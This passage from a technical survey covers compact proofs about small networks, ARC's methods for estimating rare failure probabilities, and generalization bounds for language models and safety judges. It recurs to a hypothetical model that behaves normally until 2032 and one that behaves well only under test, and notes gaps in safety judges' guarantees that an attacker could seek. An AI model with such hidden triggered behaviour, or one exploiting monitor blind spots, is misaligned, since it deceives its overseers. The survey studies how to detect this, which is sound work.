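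A proof that uses little compute can't use the figure of 1.85, because finding it requires multiplying the matrices together. It has to limit each matrix separately and combine the limits. The four matrices can stretch a vector by at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4 times, or about 30 times in all. The product reaches that only if the direction each matrix stretches most lines up with the next one's, which is rare for noise. Without a reason to rule this out here, the proof has to allow for it, which gives a limit of 43. A quicker way of measuring the matrices gives 2,732, which is more than the entire difference in score between 0 and 63.

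Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. These are small errors that no explanation covers, so the proof must assume the worst case for each one. Their fastest proof uses a better method, which limits the error to 97. An error that large could cancel the effect of a gap of about 14 between two numbers. The largest number is at least that far ahead of every smaller one in only about 40 per cent of sequences, and the proof certifies this model's answer in 29 per cent.

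More layers mean more such products. The researchers suspect that there is often no short reason why noise doesn't build up, and they suggest estimating typical behaviour instead, which would give up worst-case certainty.

### Neurons and permutations

Language models also have MLP layers, which are layers of neurons like those in the aircraft networks. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied models with one such layer that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier work had shown that these models represent numbers as angles, but could describe what the 512 neurons do only by listing their outputs. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons act like thin rectangles that together approximate the area under a curve. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the area is

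∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and k is one of a few fixed frequencies. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

Because the curve is never steeper than a known amount, the positions and widths of the rectangles are enough to bound the error for all inputs at once. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons. For the nonlinear part of the layer, it proves that the error is at most 48 to 70 per cent of the area, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 3 to 5 per cent. This shows that an explanation can compress a nonlinear layer, but it is far from a proof that the model adds correctly.

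Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, got much tighter bounds, though not for every model. They trained 100 networks to combine two permutations of five objects. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third account. Their program uses this account to build an idealised copy of each network. By symmetry, the copy scores the right answer above its nearest rival by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, so running it once gives the margin for all of them. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network can be from the copy on each input, and counts the inputs where the margin is larger than that limit.

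This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and proved at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it proved nothing for roughly half. Many of that half turned out not to fit the explanation, which nobody had noticed before the proofs failed. A program of the same kind, based on one of the earlier explanations, gave a bound of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues concede that this doesn't refute the earlier explanation, since they may have translated it too pessimistically.

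Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, work in the opposite direction, using a verifier to check explanations. Their explanations are circuits, parts of a network that supposedly produce a certain behaviour by themselves. They feed the same image to the whole network and to a copy in which everything outside the circuit is held constant, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stay close for every image in a region. Circuits found by the usual sampling methods can stop matching the network after a tiny change to the image. The method has been practical for standard vision benchmarks. It certifies which parts are enough to produce the behaviour but doesn't explain why they work.

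### Do large models have short explanations?

A proof has to assume the worst case for whatever an explanation leaves out, so a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound. The results on the largest-number task support this when the proof strategy stays the same. Models whose score tables were closer to a product of two lists got tighter bounds, though the link was moderate, accounting for 41 per cent of the variation in the clearest case. But across strategies, proofs that used more understanding gave looser bounds, because every simplification discards some of what the model does.

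In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs a promising way to choose between rival explanations, partly because they account for both accuracy and simplicity: a better explanation should give a tighter bound, a shorter proof or both. (Jaburi also worked on the permutation study.) It is less certain that a tighter bound or a shorter proof means a better explanation. The five-corner proof for Bollig's second network was short but explained hardly anything.

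A more basic objection is that a large model may have no short explanation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes current research as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" and treats it as the field's guiding belief that a human-understandable description exists. But if a model has memorised a million unrelated facts, a complete account of it would have to include all of them and so could not be short.

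But a proof can be useful even if it is too long for a person to read. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten pieces. A proof as long as the model's list of weights would be tiny compared with one that checked every prompt. A model can have memorised facts and still have a proof of that length. Unexplained noise is the harder problem, because it can make the bound useless however long the list of facts is.

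The largest attempt so far ran into this. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. To avoid writing a new proof by hand for each model, the researchers start from a crosscoder, a second trained network that describes the model's internal values at many layers as combinations of a few "features". If εₗ is the error of this description after layer l, then

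εₗ ≤ Mₗ · εₗ₋₁ + τₗ,

where Mₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and τₗ is the new error at that layer. The old error is multiplied at every step, and the researchers got no useful bound for the whole model, only for individual MLP layers. Part of τₗ arises when several features affect the same neuron. By penalising this in training, they raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 per cent at almost no cost in the accuracy of the description.

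Even a tight bound of this kind would only show that the model does well on its training text, which anyone can check by running the model on that text. The proofs about the largest number cover sequences that the models never saw in training because a formula gives the right answer for every sequence, whereas nobody has such a formula for the next word of a story.

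## Randomly initialised networks: estimating failures too rare to sample

When nobody can prove that a model never fails, the usual substitute is to test it and count the failures. Suppose the model fails on a random input with probability p. It then passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

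Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n. After n tests without a failure, a tester can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure give a limit of 0.3 per cent, and a limit of one in a billion requires three billion such tests. With a failure rate of one in a billion, a service that answers a billion requests a day would still fail about once a day.

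The limit also holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton imagines a model that works out the current year from its input and behaves normally until that year is 2032. Three billion tests on today's documents would find no failures. Changing the dates in those documents might not help, because a capable model could detect that the rest of the text doesn't fit.

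*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines low-probability estimation as the task of estimating how likely a model's output is to have a given yes-or-no property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, even when that probability is too small to find by sampling. In the 2032 example, testers could fill in at random the details they can't forge, such as the president's name. Almost all of the resulting documents would look wrong, but a few might pass as real and set off the behaviour, and sampling would probably miss those. A good estimator would give the behaviour a small positive probability without anyone having to find those documents, and the developers could then train the model to reduce it. Even a small probability matters here because the real documents of 2032 would set off the behaviour every time.

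### Deducing a probability from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, wants to deduce such probabilities from the weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. A detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case, but about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

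This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

ARC measures its methods against sampling. Running a model M on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of M's output. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that deduction can always do at least as well. It holds if every architecture M has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights θ has an explanation π of how the model works, such that for every ε:

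- G takes time O(Time(M)/ε²), at most a constant multiple of what sampling takes.
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)], so its squared error is, on average, no worse than sampling's.
- The length of π is O(|θ|), at most a constant multiple of the length of the weights.
- G is "mechanistic".

Here the context c and the rest of the input x are both random. The estimator receives c and has to estimate the average output over x. The contexts usually prevent π from simply being the right answer, because a list of answers for every context would be too long. These explanations may be as large and opaque as the network itself, and people aren't expected to read them.

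The fourth condition is still informal, but without it the principle would be trivial, since sampling meets the other three. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator derives its answer from the model's structure and does not rely on unexamined inputs resembling examined ones. Suppose a simple argument predicts an average output of 0, but the model outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the others. This is a sensible precaution with a model that might behave well only during tests, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

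The argument for the principle is that any pattern sampling can detect must have a cause. Take a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple argument gives its average output as 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect this difference, and the difference is too large to be an accident across 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated inputs. Perhaps parts of the circuit share inputs and so are correlated, in which case the explanation can include the correlation. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. Then the explanation only has to list the ten bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 cases. If it only has time to check 512, it does only slightly better than sampling, so the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, because they have more structure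 to exploit.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC's mostly unsuccessful search for a formal substitute for "mechanistic". The squared error of sampling after 1, 2, 3, … runs is proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, which add up to infinity. The researchers conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves a finite total. If that were true, people or AI systems could look for good estimators by searching for this purely formal property. About six months into the work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to one form of the conjecture, and the researchers verified it in Lean, a proof checker. This makes the main conjecture very likely false. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling.

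### One step through a ReLU layer

Every network starts training with random weights, so ARC began with random networks. Its method resembles bound propagation, but it computes each neuron's mean and variance over random inputs instead of a range.

Suppose the sum z that enters a ReLU neuron follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². Then

E[ReLU(z)] = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ)

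E[ReLU(z)²] = (μ² + σ²)·Φ(μ/σ) + μσ·φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. The variance of the output is the second quantity minus the square of the first. If μ is 0, the mean is 0.399σ and the variance is 0.341σ².

If the inputs to the earlier neurons u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and v = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both have mean 0 and variance 2. So u and v each have mean 0.564 and variance 0.682, and the output u + v has mean 1.128. We calculated these values exactly, without running the network on any inputs.

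The second layer requires an approximation. Let w = ReLU(u − v). The difference u − v has mean 0 and variance 0.682 + 0.682 = 1.364, because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are independent. If we treat the difference as Gaussian, the formula gives w a mean of 0.466, which is 17 per cent higher than the true mean of 0.399. The difference is not Gaussian, because it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both neurons are off. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up many small contributions, and the sum is much closer to Gaussian.

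*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reduces the remaining error by tracking more statistics, called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

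To get this rate, the researchers corrected a crude formula for how neurons vary together. Two different neurons in a wide random network are almost uncorrelated, so the formula causes little error for them. But a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, and the formula's error in its variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The researchers therefore calculate such terms separately. When they removed this and a related correction, the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling.

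### Faster than sampling on wide random networks

Wu and colleagues study networks with n inputs, n outputs and n neurons in every hidden layer, where the inputs are Gaussian. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time O(n/ε²). Sampling takes O(n²/ε²), because it needs about 1/ε² runs and each run takes about n² multiplications per layer. The algorithm is therefore faster by a factor of n, ignoring constants.

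The theorem requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n², and it covers networks whose neurons apply polynomials. ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments. The researchers tested networks of width up to 256 and found the true averages by running each network on 2³⁴ inputs, about 17 billion. With width 256 and four hidden layers, their algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of about 1,000. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling at K = 4, the most detailed setting.

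To test rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a switch that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They set K to 3, which takes about as much arithmetic as N = 5,695 sample runs. If that many tests found no failure, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 1 in 1,900 on the failure probability. The algorithm estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about 1 in 570,000, with a relative error below 30 per cent. That error is an average over many random networks, so the estimate for any one of them could be further off. The algorithm outperformed every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

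The method's main weakness is that its error grows with depth. The researchers conjecture that the squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, starting with networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers. Contestants may use sampling if it works better.

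The speed advantage is also in the number of arithmetic operations, not in running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the current programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware.

The general approach isn't limited to neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) applies related methods to random 3-SAT formulas, to estimate the fraction of true-or-false settings that satisfy a formula. As with randomly initialised networks, no training is involved.

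### Estimates that a better argument can overturn

The theorem about random networks is proved, but it bounds only the average error over random weights. The algorithm's estimate for a particular network comes from a heuristic argument, which uses plausible approximations without proving them, so the estimate can be wrong even when the argument is good.

Prime numbers show how this works. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. If "m is prime" and "m + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million that differ by 2. But if m is odd, so is m + 2, which doubles the estimate to about 12,500. Divisibility by 3 lowers it by a quarter, to about 9,400. After similar corrections for the larger primes, it settles at about 8,250, and the true count is 8,169. Each estimate was reasonable given the facts considered so far, but one more fact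 was enough to overturn it, which cannot happen to a correct proof.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, base their approach on this kind of reasoning. Their basic rule is to treat two quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they are not. They pose the open problem of finding a general estimator that accepts sensible uses of the rule without also accepting spurious arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it could predict that its estimates were too low, it should already have raised them.

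Heuristic estimates are useful because a proof about a large network may give no useful bound. Unexplained noise, already a problem in the largest-number models, could prevent it. Testing isn't a proof either, and it can't bring the limit on the failure rate below 3/n. Heuristic estimates can go lower, and researchers can check the method on cases that are still common enough to sample. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also expect mistakes to be correctable. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the conjecture behind this expectation, the no-coincidence principle, which holds that any behaviour that is wildly unlikely according to a heuristic argument has some structural reason. Researchers who found that reason could add it to the explanation and get a better estimate.

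However, a mistaken estimate looks just like a good one, whereas a proof visibly fails if a sound verifier's bounds are too loose. The presumption of independence is also riskiest for trained models. In a random network, three rare conditions would coincide more often than expected only by accident, but training can make them coincide if that lowers the loss.

### Trained networks

ARC's algorithm drops the high-order cumulants because they are small in a wide random network. In a trained network, some of them may be large. ARC plans to watch training and update the explanation after every step, so that the explanation records structure as it forms. One version of the matching sampling principle requires that finding the explanation take at most a constant multiple of the training time. Watching training also avoids having to work out the explanation from the finished weights alone, from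 which it might be hard to tell how the model works.

So far this is mostly a plan. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC reports partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. On the general task of finding structure and using it, *A Mike's-Eye View* says ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

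*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) shows that even tiny trained networks can be hard to understand. Its networks perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less understand has 32 weights. They have put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 weights, which takes sequences of ten numbers, and failed. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on that network.

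Training against an estimate has worked once, on a very small scale. Because the cumulant calculation is differentiable, gradient descent can lower an estimated loss without any examples. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random network of width 16. It learned well, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suspect the estimates get worse as the weights stop being random.

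For trained language models, the best evidence comes from simpler methods. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one to four layers and chose outputs that the models produce on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method could run the model roughly 100,000 times. Importance sampling did best, followed by a method closer to ARC's aims, and both beat plain sampling. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, and corrects the estimate for having favoured them. The second method splits the model's final internal values on each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so n runs yield n² artificial cases.

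Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that recombining the two parts into those artificial cases treats them as independent, when the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. In their experiments, this mainly led the method to overestimate the probability of rare events. They also criticise Wu and Hilton's scoring because it adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, partly to handle estimates of exactly zero, and nobody would know those probabilities in practice.

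Their own estimator estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common steps. If each of nine steps has a one in ten chance given the step before, the event has a one in a billion chance. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new estimator beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, as someone checking for catastrophes might, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new estimator also draws internal values from a distribution fitted to the model's typical ones, and it has to assume that this distribution holds in the rare cases that matter, which may be false.

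## Generalization bounds for language models: what learning theory can and cannot supply

ARC's methods require an account of what a network's weights do, and its researchers have not produced one for a network with 432 weights. Learning theory provides guarantees without such an account. A generalization bound is a theorem limiting how much worse a model does on new data from the training distribution than on its training data. Anyone with the training text can measure a language model's loss on it and use the bound to calculate a guaranteed maximum for the model's loss on unseen text from the same distribution.

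### The compression bound

Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one 0, the average loss is the error rate. Suppose also that the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that K bits are enough to describe the trained model. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples,

true loss ≤ training loss + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

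where the true loss is the average over new draws from the same distribution.

The proof starts with a model that somebody fixed before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true loss exceeds its average loss on the n examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). A trained model doesn't qualify, because training selected it for doing well on these very examples. The solution is to cover every model that training could have returned. Give each model h, with a description of K(h) bits, its own margin t(h), such that

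e^(−2n·t(h)²) = δ · 2^(−K(h)).

Solving for t(h) gives the square root in the theorem. By the union bound, the probability that at least one model exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is δ times the sum of 2^(−K(h)) over all models. If no description is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−K(h)) is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, a basic fact about codes. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no model exceeds its margin, including the trained one.

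With n = 10⁸ examples and a model of K = 10⁹ bits, the margin is 1.86, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. With K = 10⁷, it falls to 0.19. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. A description can also refer to anything the researchers fixed before drawing the data, such as the architecture, the random starting weights or an existing model they will fine-tune.

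Testing on held-out examples is easier if the only goal is assurance. A tester who keeps 10,000 examples out of training can treat the finished model as fixed, so the term with K disappears. For δ = 0.01, the margin is then 0.015, whatever the model's size. If the model makes no mistakes on those examples, the 3/n rule gives a lower limit. The compression bound is useful when labelled examples are too scarce to set aside. It also gives a reason why the model does well on new data: its description is too short to hold a record of the training examples.

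### From random labels to language models

Older generalization bounds depended on how many different functions an architecture can represent. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues showed why these bounds don't work for deep networks. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 photographs with random ones and trained the networks with the same settings they had used for the real labels. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, while their error on test images rose to 90 per cent, the chance level for ten classes. A bound that depends only on the architecture has to allow for this gap between training and test error, so it can't guarantee anything useful when the labels are real.

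Regularisation, a group of techniques for discouraging overly complex models, did not explain the difference. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) recounts that networks generalised well without it and usually fitted random labels even with it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the experiment shows only that an informative bound needs something more, such as compression, not that deep networks cannot generalise.

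The compression bound does distinguish memorizing random labels from learning real regularities. Recording a random choice among ten labels takes at least 3.32 bits, so a network that reproduces n random labels has a K of at least about 3.32n. The margin is then at least √(3.32 ln 2 / 2) = 1.07, however large n is. A network that has learned real regularities may have a much shorter description.

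In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained meaningful bounds for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which replaces K ln 2 with KL(Q‖P). This term measures how far Q, a distribution over weights chosen by training, is from P, a distribution fixed beforehand. If small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, Q can be broad and KL(Q‖P) can be small. The guarantee covers a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q.

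Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed cases in which gradient descent reaches a low test error, yet any bound on the gap between training and test error that holds for all the networks it might return is close to 1. A vacuous bound is therefore not evidence that a model generalises badly.

Language models raise further problems. Such a model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its usual loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, in bits. This loss has no upper limit, neighbouring tokens are not independent, and the models have far more weights than earlier work had dealt with. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved all three problems:

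- They counted whole documents as the independent examples.
- They mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the loss can then never exceed log₂(V/α).
- They trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into changes to random starting weights. The description needs only the short list, because a random seed reproduces the rest.

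"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" proves that a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small (124 million weights) has a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, where uniform guessing gives 15.62, and that its top guess is wrong at most 96.41 per cent of the time. These were the first meaningful bounds for language models, but they required extreme compression, which damaged the model. Its measured loss was 10.53 bits, and it often produced ungrammatical text. A normally trained model of the same size reached 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76, which is vacuous because uniform guessing does better.

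### Bounds for models that people use

A training set contains far more tokens than documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count each token as an example. Given the preceding text, the difference between the next token's loss and its expected value is zero on average. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sums of such differences, even though the tokens depend on each other.

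With 1.2 trillion tokens, K can be very large, so ordinary quantization was enough compression. The researchers took Meta's LLaMA2 models, in public versions with about two bits per weight, and proved these upper limits:

| Upper limit on | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights | 70 billion weights | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (bits per token) | 4.28 | 4.51 | 6.39 | 14.97 |
| Top guess wrong | 47.50% | 47.85% | 58.26% | 99.99% |
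| Right token not in top 100 | 12.56% | 14.44% | 25.04% | 99.68% |

The largest model has the weakest guarantee because of its size. At two bits per weight, the square-root term in the bound adds about 6 percentage points to the error rate for a model with 7 billion weights and about 20 points for one with 70 billion.

To test whether simple word statistics could explain such bounds, Lotfi and colleagues also computed them for models that use only the last few tokens. The best of these, which predicts each token from the one before it, had a bound of 10.5 bits on another data set, compared with 7.6 for a quantized GPT-2.

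Counting tokens as the samples narrows what the theorem covers. The theorem averages over the contexts in the training data and redraws only the next token, so it covers a new next word after the first half of a training article, but not a new article. The researchers argue that the next word is usually very uncertain, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens by memorising. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation of the quantity they bound had a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

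Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token bound. They measured model size per token as C ≈ (N/D)·b·ln 2, for N weights of b bits each and D training tokens. The gap between true and training loss is then at most

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by quantization,

where Σ depends on how much the loss varies from token to token. The largest term is proportional to C, and in the earlier bound it was proportional to √C. In their worked example, with 20 training tokens per weight, three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, C is about 1/9 and the gap is at most 1.8. This is in nats, units of 1.44 bits. The training loss is around 2 nats, and uniform guessing gives about 11. In practice, the gap is usually tiny when a model sees its data only once or a few times, so most of the 1.8 comes from the method of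 proof.

The best bounds for models with a billion weights come from describing the training run instead of the weights. Anyone who has the starting weights, the training program and the data can repeat the run and get the same model, but the data take many bits to write down. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the data with something that takes fewer bits to describe. A student model generates numbered candidate texts from a known random seed. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects candidates so that the selected texts follow the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on them. The description consists only of the selected texts' numbers, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree.

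Describing a model this way takes roughly one bit per weight when the model is trained on 20 tokens per weight, and larger models need fewer bits per weight. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit quantization, even assuming quantization doesn't make the model worse, and they improve with scale. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the description grew faster than the loss fell, and the best bound came after about one pass.

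Other ways of measuring a model's complexity have been less successful. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features that a model uses internally. Its upper bound on the loss of GPT-2 small is 14.84 bits, while the measured loss is 7.37 bits and guessing tokens uniformly at random would give 15.62 bits.

### Bounds for fine-tuning

The bounds are most useful for fine-tuning, because the description only needs to include the changes to an existing model. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, studied safety judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's answers are harmful. They fine-tuned judges with up to 8 billion weights, and the smallest form of their method stores all the changes to a model of that size in 80 bits.

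By the formula above, with δ = 0.05, a description of 80 bits gives a margin of about 1 point for the 300,567 examples of BeaverTails, the largest data set Lamb and colleagues used, and about 20 points for the 792 examples of the smallest. On BeaverTails they certified error rates of at most 16.9 to 22.6 per cent, depending on the judge. Most of that error must come from mistakes the judges already make on the training examples. LoRA, a standard method of fine-tuning, had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 points lower on test data. But its changes took at least 800,000 bits to describe, so the only limit they could prove on its error rate was 100 per cent.

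Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained guarantees for models that write out whole answers and are trained by a program that checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Such a model picks its words partly at random, which the basic theorem doesn't allow for, so they treated the random numbers as part of the input. This makes the answer a fixed function of the question and those numbers. They trained a model with 4 billion weights in the ordinary way, then trained a second one to imitate it with very few adjustable numbers. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 per cent above that of the original model, and within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured accuracy. The second model kept 84 to 97 per cent of the accuracy of the model it imitated.

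### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. This guarantee doesn't require the model to have a short description, or even to be good.

Suppose a classifier scores every possible label, giving higher scores to labels that look less plausible. We set aside 99 labelled examples that played no part in training, compute the score of each example's correct label, and use the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new input, we return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the 99 examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, and no scores are tied, then the score of the new example's correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The returned set contains the correct label exactly when that rank is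 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90 per cent. In general, for a coverage of 1 − α with n examples, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

A poor classifier gets the same guarantee but returns larger sets, and a useless one might return nine labels out of ten. The method is also harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody can list every possible answer to an open question. Lamb and colleagues point out that such methods certify a fixed model using only held-out examples and so can't show which features of the model or its training made it reliable.

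### What the guarantees leave open

Generalization bounds and conformal prediction both give guarantees about averages. A judge with a certified error rate of at most 17 per cent could miss every harmful answer of one type, if that type made up 10 per cent of the data and the judge did well on the rest. Likewise, prediction sets can reach 90 per cent coverage while always omitting the right label for a particular tenth of inputs, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

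The guarantees also hold only for the distribution that supplied the examples. Lamb and colleagues state that a safety judge falls outside the guarantee if the model it supervises, that model's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the mix of user requests changes. An operator who adds one line to the system prompt would therefore need a new certificate. Zhu and colleagues give a bound for a new domain, but it requires labelled examples from that domain. The term for the model's length then disappears, leaving an ordinary test on fresh data.

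Another problem is that the guarantee often covers a compressed copy and not the model people use. The first bound for GPT-2 concerned a copy that could barely write, the LLaMA2 bounds concern two-bit versions, and requential coding gives a bound for the student and not the teacher. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, found a way to carry the guarantee over. The original model can be wrong only where the copy is wrong or the two disagree, so

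error of the original ≤ error of the copy + rate of disagreement.

Measuring how often a model and its compressed copy disagree requires fresh inputs but no labels. If the copy's error is at most 10 per cent and the two models disagree on 4 per cent of 10,000 inputs, the original's error is at most about 15.5 per cent, including 1.5 percentage points to allow for chance. Bazinet and colleagues applied this method to classifiers up to the size of GPT-2. The method helps only if the copy behaves much like the original, and the first compressed GPT-2 did not.

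Even a perfect bound on a language model's next-token loss would leave out most of what users care about. Finzi and colleagues note that bounding the quality of the text a model generates may be more relevant.

Finally, two models can have the same loss on the training distribution and behave differently elsewhere. This is called underspecification, because the data and the loss don't determine which of these models training returns. For example, Hilton imagines a model that behaves normally until 2032. On today's documents, it has the same loss as a version without the hidden behaviour. If the hidden behaviour adds 1,000 bits to a description of 10⁷ bits, the bound with 10⁸ examples rises by only about 0.00001.

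### What examples cannot teach

Two theorems by Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, describe cases in which training examples are not enough, however many there are.

The first concerns inputs that are zero in every training example. Gradient descent changes each weight in the first layer in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. If that input is always zero, the data never affect the weight, however many such examples there are. The weight keeps its random starting value, apart from any shrinking that the optimiser applies to all weights regardless of the data.

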